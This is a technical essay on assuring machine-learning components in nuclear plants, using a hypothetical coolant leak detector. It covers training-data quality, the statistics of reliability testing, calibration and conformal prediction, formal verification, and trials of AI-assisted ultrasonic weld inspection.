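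None of this checks whether the model has learned to detect leaks. Adelard expects independent teams checking this to be limited largely to testing the model from outside. Newer tools might help, for example by highlighting the sensors that contributed most to a warning. But ONR requires an especially comprehensive demonstration of any new technique before a licensee uses it to build confidence, so someone would first have to show that the tool highlights the right sensors.

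Developers of many commercial products start from a model that another company has trained and adjust it with data for the task. The licensee may not know what data the original model learned from, and that model could contain a backdoor, a hidden flaw, deliberate or accidental, that makes it misbehave in particular circumstances. Adelard thinks pre-trained models may still be acceptable in many lower-hazard uses, where building one from scratch would be disproportionate. ONR already expects manufacturers of off-the-shelf devices to supply enough information for a proper assessment, which can include source code. For a learned component, the nearest equivalent to source code is the training data, which a supplier might be even less willing to hand over.

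### Testing the argument from data

The training data define much of what a machine learning system should do, as a specification would, so an assessor has to judge them just as closely. In 2021 Adelard told ONR that data management had as much impact on machine learning products as software development, yet the SAPs did not discuss it in detail. In its 2026 report, Adelard proposes that licensees justify their data under three principles: relevance, integrity, and sufficiency and completeness. Engineers face similar problems when they use a device's record in earlier use as evidence. Adelard still lists how to apply the principles to training data as a research topic.

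#### Relevance

Relevant data represent the conditions in which the component will work. An assessor can trace each recording to its source and check the type of sensor, the sampling rate and the state of the plant. The assessor can also easily compare the range of each signal in the training data with its range at the plant. If humidity in the simulated leaks never exceeds 60%, but the room reaches 75% in summer, the detector will work outside the range of its training data for part of the year.

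Matching ranges are not enough, however, because all forty signals could be within their usual limits in a combination that the training data doesn't contain. Nor can anyone fully check whether the simulated leaks resemble real leaks at this plant, because there are hardly any real ones to compare them with. This is the largest gap in the leak detector's safety case, and good record-keeping cannot close it.

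#### Integrity

Integrity concerns whether the data are accurate, complete in their details and secure from tampering. If assessors check 300 randomly chosen labels and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. For the leak detector, even 1% may be too many. The claim allows about 10 misses in a test on 1,000 recordings labelled "leak". If 10 of those recordings actually show normal running, a perfect detector would classify them correctly but be marked as missing 10 leaks.

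The opposite error, labelling a leak as normal running, is more dangerous. The records of normal running come from the plant, and the supplier labels them "no leak" because nobody reported one. If a valve seeped unnoticed for three weeks, the model will be trained on those weeks as examples of normal running. Auditors checking the labels won't find this error unless they have other evidence of the leak, such as the quantity of water that operators added to the circuit.

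Errors can also enter when developers prepare the data. They may remove outliers, some of which may be the readings a real leak would produce. Adelard wants a documented technical justification for how developers select and prepare training data, which would at least let an assessor ask what they removed.

Another check is whether the training and test data are properly separate. An hour-long simulated leak produces 3,600 sets of readings, one per second, each almost identical to the next. If the supplier shuffles all the readings before dividing them, readings from the same leak will appear in both the training and test data, and the detector can pass the test by recognising leaks it has already seen. Assigning each leak entirely to one set or the other avoids this. Adelard points out that even properly separated test data can't expose a deficiency it shares with the training data because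 both came from the same source.

#### Sufficiency and completeness

There must also be enough data for training and testing, and the data must cover the conditions that matter, including accidents and failures of other equipment. More data usually improve a model, with diminishing returns. Adelard notes that many public collections for image recognition contain millions of labelled pictures. The amount the leak detector needs depends on the model and on how complicated the inputs are, so the size of those collections isn't a target for it.

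Coverage is easier to examine if the supplier lists the factors that make one leak differ from another. Suppose there are eight, including the leak's size, position and rate of growth, and the simulator uses five values of each. There are 390,625 possible combinations, so 50,000 simulated leaks can cover at most 13% of them. But there are only 700 pairs of values from different factors, and each pair would appear about 2,000 times on average. An assessor can reasonably insist that the data include every pair, and ask which larger combinations the supplier had reason to include. The count leaves out any factor that nobody thought of, and Adelard accepts that most licensees will be unable to claim that their training data contain every possible event.

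The right proportion of leaks in the data is also debatable. Suppose the plant has one hour-long leak in ten years. Only about 1 second in 88,000 would then show a leak, and a model that always output "no leak" would be right 99.999% of the time. Adelard gives leak monitoring as an example where developers might deliberately include too many leaks, to make sure that the model learns to detect them. The training data then no longer match the operational profile. A model trained on equal numbers of leaks and non-leaks may greatly overestimate the probability of a leak, and give more false warnings unless the developers correct for it. The same issue applies to test data, so an assessor needs to know the proportions behind any score the supplier quotes.

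### Plant, commercial and simulated data

The three common sources of data have different weaknesses:

| Source | Main advantage | Main weakness | What an assessor could ask of the leak detector's supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant itself | Most likely to represent the intended use | Few faults or accidents | Could the "normal" records contain unnoticed leaks? |
| Commercial or open collections | Large and varied | Different conditions, often with unclear origins | Which plants and sensors did the recordings come from? |
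| Simulation | As many examples as the developers want, including accidents | Simplified physics | Which kinds of leak can the simulator not produce? |

Accident data are scarce because plants are designed and run to prevent accidents. Adelard observes that faults make up a very small fraction of real records, although a plant often relies most on its safety functions during a fault. Pooling records from several plants would give the licensee more examples of leaks, but these would be somewhat less relevant because the pipes, sensors and ventilation would differ.

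Simulation fills the gap but adds an assumption about how well the simulator matches the plant. Adelard thinks it will be hard to build confidence in a model trained only on simulated data, because even the most detailed simulator makes approximations and small differences in data can have unpredictable effects on the result. It prefers to use simulation to strengthen other data where they are weak. The safety claim is about leaks, and the leak detector depends entirely on the simulator for its leak data.

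An assessor should therefore treat the simulator as part of the safety case. ONR's draft principles already call for verification, validation and a clear account of assumptions and uncertainties for the computer models that engineers use to analyse structures. The supplier of the leak detector could meet a similar standard by reproducing known leaks in the simulator and comparing the simulated signals with the original recordings.

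If the licensee can find five real leaks in its own records, it has to decide whether to use them for training or testing. Adding five examples to 50,000 simulated ones would probably change the model very little. If the licensee keeps them for testing, they are the only direct check on whether training in the simulator has carried over to the plant. Missing two of the five would be strong evidence against a claim that the detector misses 1 leak in 100. Detecting all five would be weaker evidence for the claim, because a detector that missed one real leak in three would still catch all five 13% of the time.

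### What the standards add

The closest thing to a general standard is ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024. It covers the use of AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and the use of AI to develop safety functions. It also discusses methods of verification, validation and risk control. According to Adelard, it aims to be consistent with IEC 61508, the main general standard for the safety of electronic and programmable systems. Because it is a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements that a licensee could claim to have met. ISO and IEC later began work on a successor, TS 22440, that would include requirements.

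Two other publications help less directly. ISO/IEC 42001 deals with how an organisation manages AI, including its risks and data, so a supplier could comply with it and still produce a poor leak detector. ISO/PAS 8800 is about road vehicles, but it recognises that an AI component may cause harm through outputs that are not good enough, as well as through systematic errors and random hardware faults. The first of these categories is useful for the leak detector, which could miss seepage even with its hardware and code working as designed. Adelard finds the principles of ISO/PAS 8800 useful but not directly applicable to nuclear plants.

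For nuclear instrumentation, ONR's software guide still refers licensees to the 2009 editions of IEC 60880 and IEC 62138, which cover conventional software development. These standards remain a reasonable basis for assessing the program that runs a model, but they provide no test of whether the model's training data are adequate.

The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is more specific about the argument a developer should make. It proceeds in stages from the component's safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment, and gives a pattern of claims and evidence for each stage. A licensee could use it to organise the leak detector's case and find missing evidence. The licensee would still have to decide how many kinds of leak are enough and defend that decision to ONR.

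### Language models as authors and reviewers

Licensees could also use AI to write or check the safety case itself. Supporters think it could help people work with documents that are too long for anyone to hold in mind. *Revolutionising nuclear safety documentation*, published by World Nuclear News, gives the example of asking what would happen to the safety claims for a crane if it operated twice as often. The article concedes that the models make mistakes, "but so can we", and proposes to manage this with clear measurements of performance. ONR has used AI, with human oversight, to improve the drafting of its own revised principles. Adelard is warier, because there is generally no way to stop language models from making fluent errors. The worst error in a safety case may be an omission, because if the model lists six claims that depend on the crane and leaves out a seventh, nothing in the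 answer looks wrong.

It is difficult to establish how often this happens. Adelard summarises a March 2025 NASA literature review by Graydon and Lehman, which covered at least 42 works on using language models to write or assess safety arguments. Some of those works had the models look for reasons why an argument might fail, which seems safer than having them write the argument, because a person can dismiss a bad objection. Graydon and Lehman found that a model might offset some human bias but add bias from its training data. They also identified obstacles to research, including subjective assessors, a shortage of example arguments and randomness in the models' output. A single error rate would mean little if assessors disagreed about what counts as an error. A licensee could get a more useful figure by inserting known mistakes into old safety cases and counting how many the model finds and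 how many sound passages it wrongly criticises. The licensee should also avoid using the same model to write and review an argument, since it would be likely to miss the same problems both times.

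## How many tests a reliability claim needs, and what they prove

Good development and well-chosen data should lower the leak detector's miss rate, but they don't give a figure for it. Engineers can estimate the rate by statistical testing, in which they draw test cases at random, in the proportions the plant would produce them, and count the failures. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, give a precedent that involves conventional software. The computer-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a probability of failure per demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published a similar method for a digital control system, also running conventional software, at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho.

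### Counting failure-free tests

Suppose the leak detector misses a fraction *p* of leaks. It catches any one randomly chosen leak with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent leaks in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim a miss rate of at most *p* with confidence *C*, the licensee needs so many tests that a detector with a miss rate of *p* would probably have failed at least one:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

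Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*). For a claim of 1 in 100 at 95% confidence, *n* must be at least −2.996 ÷ −0.01005, or 298.1, so the detector must catch 299 leaks without a miss. At 95% confidence, the minimum *n* is close to 3 ÷ *p* when *p* is small.

| Claimed pfd | Tests at 50% confidence | Tests at 95% | Tests at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
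| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A probabilistic safety analysis adds up the risk from the whole plant. ONR accepts 50% confidence for a best estimate in this analysis, but expects higher confidence when a licensee uses the tests to justify equipment.

Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that the 95% means software worse than the claim would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. This differs from the probability that this detector meets the claim, which also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

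### What one miss does to the count

If the detector misses one leak, the licensee can still make the claim, but only with a longer test. The condition becomes

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − *C*

where the left-hand side is the chance of at most one miss. For 1 in 100 at 95% confidence, the count rises from 299 leaks to 473. With two misses it is 628, and with five it is 1,049.

The licensee has to choose the number of permitted misses before testing starts. Suppose it plans 299 tests with no misses permitted, sees one miss, and then extends the test to 473. A detector with a true miss rate of exactly 1 in 100 can now pass with either no misses in 299 tests or one miss in 473, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. An assessor should ask to see the test plan and its date.

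With conventional software, the usual response to a failure is to correct the fault and start the count again. That makes less sense for a learned component, because correcting it means retraining, which produces a different model. A longer test that permits a few misses is also less likely to reject a good detector. A detector that misses 1 leak in 500, a fifth of the miss rate the claim allows, would fail the 299-leak test 45% of the time but the 1,049-leak test only 2% of the time. The assessor should still check which leaks the detector missed, because five misses across different kinds of leak are less worrying than five misses of slow seepage.

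All these counts depend on conditions that cannot be checked with the formula. Bishop and Povyakalo list the conditions in IEC 61508, which include independent tests, a test mix that matches real demands, and a reliable way to detect failures. A learned component must also stay unchanged after the test.

### Are the tests independent?

An hour-long leak gives the classifier 3,600 sets of readings, but it is one demand and counts as one test. Similarly, if an engineer makes 300 test leaks by slightly varying 30 originals, and the classifier always catches or misses all the variants of an original together, they count as only 30 tests. Catching them all supports a claim that the miss rate is at most 9.5%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent tests would support.

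Learned components tend to repeat their misses. Adelard's 2021 review for ONR looked at programs that track pedestrians through video. One of the best failed to detect about 24% of individual appearances, and it lost 22% of the people for more than four-fifths of their time in view. If its misses had been independent from one image to the next, it would have lost hardly anyone for that long. The leak detector may likewise miss a leak in the first second and keep missing it for the rest of the hour.

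The equipment can also make one test's result depend on an earlier test. ONR says that every test must start with the system in an identical state. If the classifier uses the last ten minutes of readings, engineers must clear those readings between tests, or traces of one leak could help it detect the next.

Even slight doubt that tests are independent can change how an assessor should interpret a perfect score. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) modelled an assessor who starts out 75% confident that a system's probability of failure on demand is no worse than 1 in 100,000 and wants to claim 1 in 10,000. If the assessor has some doubt about independence, failure-free tests at first raise confidence in the claim and eventually lower it, because a very long perfect run starts to suggest that the tests are too easy or that the scoring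 overlooks failures. For example, a leak detector with a true miss rate of 1 in 1,000 has about 1 chance in 22,000 of catching 10,000 independent leaks in a row. An assessor who sees that result should check the test before accepting it as evidence of reliability.

Salako and Zhao found that the decline does not occur for a protection system simple enough that it might have no faults, because having no faults would plausibly explain a record without failures. They don't treat the machine-learning software in self-driving cars as possibly fault-free, and doing so would be hard to justify for the leak detector.

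### Does the test mix match the plant?

The operational profile matters because a miss rate is an average over different kinds of leak. Suppose 95% of leaks are sudden and the detector misses 0.2% of them, while 5% are slow seepage and it misses 10% of those. The overall miss rate is

0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.69%

and the detector meets its claim of 1%. If the plant's seals age and seepage rises to 20% of leaks, the rate becomes

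0.80 × 0.2% + 0.20 × 10% = 2.16%

and the claim fails, although nobody has touched the detector. The limit is reached when seepage makes up about 8% of leaks.

The licensee would struggle to show whether seepage makes up more or less than 8% of leaks. If all five real leaks in its records were sudden, the same formula would let it claim with 95% confidence only that the share is below 45%. The mix of leaks used in the test is therefore largely an engineering judgement.

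Language models pose the same problem with a much wider range of inputs. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Its overall accuracy would be about 87% if nine in ten questions were like the first set and the rest like the second, and about 59% if those proportions were reversed. These mixes are only illustrative, and any single accuracy figure for a model that summarises plant data is also only illustrative until someone has recorded what operators ask it.

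Bishop and Povyakalo worked out how much the wrong mix of demands in a failure-free test can weaken a reliability claim. Their method divides each kind of demand's share of real demands by the number of times that kind appeared in the test. The largest result, multiplied by 3.0 for 95% confidence, is a conservative upper limit on the probability of failure on demand (pfd), provided the kind that produced it appeared at least three times. For example, a test on 299 leaks with 5% seepage would include about 15 cases of seepage. If seepage is really 20% of leaks, the limit is 0.20 ÷ 15 × 3.0, or 4%, even though the detector caught every leak in the test.

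Adding only 45 seepage leaks to the test, for a total of 60, brings the limit back to 1% for any seepage share up to 20%. Bishop and Povyakalo give a similar example with 3,000 tests, only 6 of them on the rarest of five classes of demand. If that class turned out to be ten percentage points more common than expected, the limit would rise from 0.1% to 4%. With 300 extra tests on that class, it would rise only to about 0.2%.

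Extra tests can make up for testing known leaks in the wrong proportions, but not for leaving out a kind of leak entirely. If the simulator cannot produce seepage, and seepage is 5% of real leaks, the detector might miss all of it. Tests on sudden leaks, however many, then cannot support a claim that the miss rate is below 5%. Extra tests also don't help if simulated seepage differs from real seepage, because the 10% miss rate would be wrong.

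### Is the scoring right, and is it still the same model?

A person or a program has to decide whether the detector passed each test. Bishop and Povyakalo consider this fairly easy for a reactor protection system, since every simulated fault should end in a reactor trip. It is also easy for simulated leaks, apart from borderline cases, but not for recordings from the plant. Adelard expects people will have to label or review most AI test cases by hand, which limits how many a licensee can run.

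Overlooked misses make the detector look better than it is. If reviewers overlook one miss in five, a test on 299 leaks with no recorded misses supports a claim that the miss rate is at most 1.25%, and the licensee needs 373 leaks to claim 1%. This correction is simple only because the example supplies the reviewers' error rate. The licensee could measure that rate by adding known misses to the results and counting how many the reviewers find.

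An accurate overall error rate can also hide a high rate of missed hazards. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied records that show when a classifier was wrong but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a hazard. They found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. Suppose a log shows 4 errors in 50,000 decisions, an error rate of 0.008%. If 100 of those decisions concerned leaks and two of the errors were misses, the classifier missed 2% of the leaks. Salako and Muhammad assume that the correct answers are known, so errors in the labels would add to the uncertainty.

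False warnings need a separate test because ONR limits this kind of statistical testing to systems that act on demand, and normal operation isn't a demand. The licensee would have to count false warnings over time. If they occur independently at a steady rate, three months without one is just enough to claim, at 95% confidence, that they average no more than one a month.

Finally, the results apply only to the exact version tested. ONR expects the tested configuration to be identical to the one in use, which for the leak detector includes the warning threshold as well as the model. If the supplier retrains the detector every year, the supplier needs at least 299 fresh leaks each year to test it.

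### Why neighbouring cases say little

Pockets of wrong answers can lie between passed tests, even in cases that are not borderline. Adelard notes that AI algorithms have gone wrong far from any expected boundary between categories.

A simplified detector shows how this can happen. Suppose it scales each of its forty readings from 0 to 1, adds some, subtracts others, and gives a warning if the total is above zero. For one recorded leak, the total is 0.3. A tester moves every reading up or down by 0.01, choosing each direction at random. The changes mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 0.06. Fewer than one in a million of these variations would stop the warning, so the tester could try thousands and conclude that the detector is robust. But if all forty changes lower the total, it falls by 0.4 and the detector gives no warning. A neural network is more complicated than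 a sum, but small changes can add up in the same way.

An attacker could search for the harmful combination. It could also arise by accident, since a fault in a shared power supply may shift many sensors together in a way that random noise never would.

The test-count formula still holds, because it does not require the detector to behave smoothly between test cases. A fair random sample of leaks includes the detector's weak spots in proportion to how often the plant reaches them, so 299 successes support a claim that the detector misses no more than 1 leak in 100. They do not support a claim about one particular leak, or about a plant condition that the sample rarely included.

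### What a confidence score means

Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1 before they give an answer. Adelard says there is little evidence of how such scores relate to the probability of a correct output, and advises against relying on them in operation. A score of 0.99 may not mean a 99% chance of being right, so operators could be wrong to ignore a warning because the display shows a low score. The model learns its scores from the same data as its answers, so a gap in the data can affect both.

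Developers can improve the scores by calibrating them on data the model did not see in training. They compare the scores with the actual results and adjust the scale until, for example, about 90% of the cases scored 0.9 are leaks. Good calibration alone does not make a model useful. A detector that gave each second of data the same score, equal to the overall frequency of leaks, would be perfectly calibrated but would never distinguish a leak from normal running.

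Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose developers calibrate the leak detector on equal numbers of leaks and non-leaks. On that mix, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a leak. In a plant with one hour-long leak in ten years, the odds of a leak at any moment, before considering the score, are about 1 to 88,000. Multiplying these odds by 99 gives roughly 1 to 900, so a score of 0.99 corresponds to about a 0.1% chance of a leak. The developers can correct for this if they know the true frequency of leaks.

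#### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction sets thresholds with a mathematical guarantee that holds however poor the underlying model is. For the leak detector, the developers could set aside 999 leaks, record the model's score for each, and put the warning threshold at the tenth-lowest score. If the next leak comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. The detector misses the leak only if its score is one of the lowest ten, so the chance of a miss is 1%.

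That 1% is an average over all the sets of 999 leaks that the developers might have drawn. For the set they drew, there is about a 46% chance that the detector's true miss rate is above 1%. To be 95% confident that it is no higher than 1%, they would have to lower the threshold to the fifth-lowest score, so that the detector missed only four of the 999. The calculation is the same as for a test that permits four misses, which needs at least 913 leaks.

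If the model is poor, meeting the guarantee may require a threshold so low that the detector gives false warnings almost constantly. The guarantee also applies to the average across all leaks, not to each kind, so a detector that misses 1% of leaks overall could miss 0.2% of sudden leaks and 16% of seepage. Developers can set a threshold for each kind, but then they need hundreds of examples of each and a way to tell which kind they are facing. If the 999 leaks came from the simulator, the guarantee covers only simulated leaks.

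#### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to add a detector for inputs unlike the training data, which could alert operators when they shouldn't trust the classifier. The simplest version checks ranges. If humidity never exceeded 60% in the training data, a one-line rule can flag a reading of 61%, and an engineer can verify that rule completely.

Unusual combinations of ordinary readings are harder to recognise. The usual methods measure how far an input lies from the training examples, or use a second model that learns what normal inputs look like. Developers can test these methods only on unfamiliar inputs they have thought of. A monitor that recognises 95% of stuck sensors may recognise a much smaller share of leaks of a kind missing from the simulator, and there is no general way to calculate its detection rate for those leaks from its rate for stuck sensors.

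The classifier misses slow seepage because the readings look like normal running, and such a monitor may miss it for the same reason. Making the monitor more sensitive would also produce more false alarms. If it flagged just 1% of normal seconds, it would produce about 315,000 flags a year. A licensee can reasonably use a monitor to reveal some sensor faults and changes in the plant, but should not subtract the leaks it might catch from the claimed miss rate until it has been tested on those leaks.

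### Proving a property instead of sampling

In formal verification, engineers state a property, such as "no change of up to 1% in any reading turns this warning off", and a program tries to prove it for every input in that range instead of testing a sample. In the simplified detector above, forty changes of 0.01 can lower the total by at most 0.4, which proves that any leak scoring more than 0.4 still triggers the warning. Such changes can silence the warning for the leak that scored 0.3, and the program would report a combination of readings that does so.

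To check a neural network, a verification program calculates the range of values each unit could take, layer by layer. A common type of unit passes on a positive value and replaces a negative one with zero. If a unit's range includes both positive and negative values, the program may have to examine two cases. Thirty such units could mean about a billion combinations, so verification programs use approximations to rule out many at once. They end with a proof, a counterexample or no answer in the time available.

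How hard it is to prove a property of a network depends on how much the inputs may vary as well as on the network's size. A standard test case is a set of aircraft collision avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. Verification tools have proved properties of these networks across wide ranges of input, such as that they never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Since 2022, VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, has included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but the properties to be proved concern only very small changes to particular images. A network for forty sensors could be small enough for useful proofs, though feeding it ten minutes of readings at a time would raise the number of inputs from 40 to 24,000.

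For the leak detector, the main obstacle is deciding what to prove. It must warn whenever there is a leak, but nobody can write down which readings mean "leak". Adelard points out that if engineers could specify the right output for every input, they could probably build the function without AI. They can specify parts of the behaviour, for example that the detector must warn whenever pressure falls by more than 5 bar in a minute, or that higher humidity must never cancel a warning. Both would be worth proving, but a conventional alarm could do the first by itself.

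Proofs about small changes in the readings also leave most of the reliability question unanswered. They show that the detector gives the same answer for similar readings, but that answer may be wrong. If the detector misses a recorded leak, a proof may establish only that it would miss all similar leaks. An assessor should also check that the proof covers the installed program, since rounding in the plant's computer can differ from the arithmetic in the proof.

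### Can a learned component match conventional software?

Adelard concluded in a March 2026 report that it is currently infeasible for an AI component to achieve the same reliability as conventional software, whether measured per demand or per year. It considers the lack of a complete specification and the limits of testing "effectively insurmountable" with available technology for all but the simplest applications. Elsewhere in the report, it says only that nobody can at present *show* an AI component to be as reliable as conventional equipment should be. This is a different claim, because a leak detector might miss only 1 leak in 10,000 without anyone being able to demonstrate it.

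Adelard's reasons support the claim about what can be demonstrated much better than the claim about what a component can achieve. They concern what assessors can specify, trace and test, and include no comparison of measured failure rates. Adelard also gives too much weight to the objection that tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, because a claim about an average failure rate does not require testing most of them. A fair random sample of 299 leaks with no failures supports a rate of 1 in 100 whether there are a thousand possible inputs or 10⁸⁰.

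The stronger reason is that the sample may not be fair, because the leak detector's training and test leaks come from one simulator and share its gaps. Conventional software can face the same difficulty, but its licensee doesn't have to rely on testing alone. ONR and other nuclear regulators regard it as widely accepted that assessing software cannot be limited to testing the end product. For the low-pressure alarm, an engineer can read the specification, follow it into the code and show that the code treats slow and fast falls in pressure the same way. Most of that support is missing for the leak detector, so its safety argument has to rely more on a test whose sample may not be fair.

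Without the simulator, little evidence remains. Catching all five real leaks in the licensee's records would support, at 95% confidence, a miss rate of no more than 45%. Demonstrating even the pfd of 0.3 that ONR allows for computer-based systems without a detailed justification would take nine real leaks, all of them caught. The licensee's claim would take 299, which at one leak every ten years would need about 3,000 years of records.

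Adelard's judgement is therefore sound for this detector and for others whose demands are rare and hard to reproduce. It is less secure where engineers can make many realistic test cases, as they can for some inspection tasks by putting known flaws into real metal. The reliability claims for such tasks could also be modest. A pfd of 1 in 10, the weakest in Class 3, needs only 29 failure-free tests at 95% confidence, which is few enough for a licensee to make each one realistic.

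## What trials on nuclear tasks have measured

Engineers have tested learned components more realistically on weld inspection than on any other nuclear task, because they can put known cracks into real metal and keep the positions secret. Researchers have also run large trials on predicting when the cooling of nuclear fuel will break down. The tests are much weaker for diagnosing faults and accidents from plant readings, as the leak detector does.

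### Models against human inspectors

In an ultrasonic inspection, a probe sends sound into the metal and records the echoes. Cracks return echoes, but so do the grains and edges of the weld, and an analyst has to tell them apart. Welds between two different metals are especially hard to inspect because their coarse structure bends and spreads the sound.

In *Virtual round robin 2*, Virkkunen, Koskinen and Siljama (2023) gave inspectors identical recordings of a weld of this kind and asked them to find the flaws. The researchers had made most of the 65 flaws by copying echoes from about ten cracks into the recordings at varying strengths. The five inspectors who returned results each found between 16 and 52 flaws and made 3 to 18 false calls, marking a flaw where there was none. A model from the Finnish company Trueflaw and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body,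 found 64 flaws and made 23 false calls.

Inspectors seem to have missed so many flaws because they concentrated on the central probe angles. The recordings held echoes from many angles, and some flaws showed up at only a few of them. In a practice run, one of the researchers missed most of the flaws but recognised each one when a colleague pointed it out. The model treats every angle the same way, which is a good reason to expect it to have some advantage in similar inspections.

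The size of the advantage is much less certain. If the 65 flaws were independent, finding 64 would support a miss rate of at most 7% at 95% confidence. Finding all of ten independent cracks would only support a miss rate of at most 26%. The right figure probably lies between the two, because copies of one crack looked different in different surroundings. Some of those cracks had supplied training data for the model, but Virkkunen and colleagues expect this overlap to matter little, since the two sets of scans look quite different.

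The people who built the model also had ties to the test. Trueflaw created the flawed recordings and employs Siljama. After the practice run, the researchers removed or replaced some flaws they considered too hard. However, the model was designed for a slightly different scan, which may have added false calls. The result supports using such a model alongside an analyst but gives no dependable miss rate for a model used alone.

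### How to read a probability-of-detection curve

A single miss rate hides the effect of size, since a deep crack is usually easier to find than a shallow one. Engineers therefore draw a probability-of-detection (POD) curve, which plots the chance of finding a crack against its size. In a separate article, Virkkunen describes two standard ways to estimate the curve. One relates the strength of the echo to the size of the crack. The other uses only whether the inspection found each crack, and often fits a curve of this form:

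ln(POD ÷ (1 − POD)) = α + β ln *a*

Here *a* is the crack size, and the test results determine α and β. Suppose an inspection finds half of all 2 mm cracks and 90% of 4 mm cracks. The odds of detection rise from 1:1 to 9:1, so each doubling in size multiplies the odds by nine. For 8 mm cracks, the curve gives odds of 81:1, or a 98.8% chance of detection, even if the test contained no cracks that large.

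According to *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019), an inspection's performance is usually summarized as the smallest crack size it detects at least 90% of the time, at 95% confidence. If the fitted curve of detection probability against crack size reaches 90% at 4 mm, its lower confidence limit might not reach 90% until 5 mm, and the licensee could then claim only 5 mm. The inspection might still miss one 5 mm crack in ten, which is equivalent to a pfd of 1 in 10. To demonstrate 90% detection at 95% confidence for a single crack size, without a curve, the inspection would have to find 29 cracks out of 29.

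The curve needs fewer cracks of each size because it assumes that detection improves steadily with size. That assumption failed in the 2023 trial, where inspectors missed some of the largest flaws, probably because the surrounding noise and the angle of the echo mattered more than size. The model missed too few flaws for anyone to fit a curve to its results.

A learned component may also miss a large crack because its training data contained few like it. An assessor should therefore look at the individual misses as well as the curve. One missed 8 mm crack among dozens of detections might barely change the curve, but it could be the first sign of a type of crack that the model doesn't detect.

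### Qualifying a model for use

The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) has a procedure that combines a written technical justification with practical trials to decide whether an inspection method is good enough. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) adapts the procedure to learned components, and the fifth issue of ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) now lists that guidance.

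Engineers can justify much of a conventional inspection's performance by physical reasoning. They know how sound reflects from a crack at a given angle, so they can test a few of the worst cases and argue that the inspection will also find easier cracks. ENIQ expects the justification for a machine learning model to depend more on experiment. The supplier must freeze the model before the trial, and the trial must be blind, with no information about the test data reaching the developers. One possible pass mark is detecting every flaw at or above the target size.

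Worst-case flaws are harder to choose when testing a model. A flaw that is physically hard to detect, for example because of an awkward angle, is still a sensible test. But a model might find that flaw and miss an easier one of a type that was rare in its training data, so ENIQ suggests treating rare types as worst cases too. The qualification body can only do this if the supplier describes the training data in enough detail.

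ENIQ wants a model to be qualified even if it only double-checks a human analyst's work, because its output could influence the analyst's judgement. When the model decides which data the analyst looks at, how well it detects flaws matters most, because the rest of the data may go unexamined.

The Ringhals plant in Sweden has used a model in this more demanding role. The inspection covers the openings where metal tubes pass through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Analysts normally review the equivalent of four miles of data for each lid, working in shifts while the reactor is shut down. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) reports that a frozen model took over the first screening in 2025. ASNT's *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing* reports that the Swedish Qualification Centre issued the qualification. According to EPRI Journal, this was the first AI application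 in a nuclear plant to need regulatory approval.

In the blind trial, the model had to find every known flaw in the test pieces before any analyst saw the data, and it did. Every analyst who then took the test with its help passed. EPRI helped to develop the model and also publishes the journal in which the article appeared. The article doesn't give the number of flaws, so an assessor can't tell how high the model's miss rate could be despite its perfect score. The analysts' results are also hard to interpret without a comparison group who took the same test unaided.

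In earlier field trials, the model flagged about 3% of the data, which would leave analysts about 200 metres to review out of every four miles. Analysts at Ringhals didn't trust the model at first, so they reviewed everything, and within several days they were confident that it was missing nothing. That review is weak evidence about the model's miss rate, since most of the metal was probably sound. The blind trial is much better evidence, and the analysts still had access to all the data.

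### When the metal changes

In *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial Trueflaw model for the NRC. They work at two US national laboratories, Pacific Northwest (PNNL) and Oak Ridge, so the trial was independent of the supplier. They scanned their own test pieces, which contained fatigue cracks and machined notches in welds between different metals, and had a qualified inspector check every mark the model made.

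The model detected 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies it found 37 out of 40. Only 44% of its marks corresponded to real flaws, so it must have made about 47 false calls. Elen's *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* also reports that an updated version found all the flaws but made even more false calls. Finding 40 out of 40 independent flaws supports a miss rate of at most 7%. An assessor should ask whether the supplier knew which flaws the first version missed and used that information in the update, because this would make the figure less convincing.

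The laboratories had collected these scans by the same procedure as the model's training data. In their experiments with simpler research models, the training and test conditions differed more. They trained one neural network on scans of a steel plate with four saw cuts, then tested it on scans of a steel pipe with three fatigue cracks. The network labelled every image as sound, so it missed all 128 images that contained a flaw. Its accuracy was still 73%, because the other 352 images were flaw-free.

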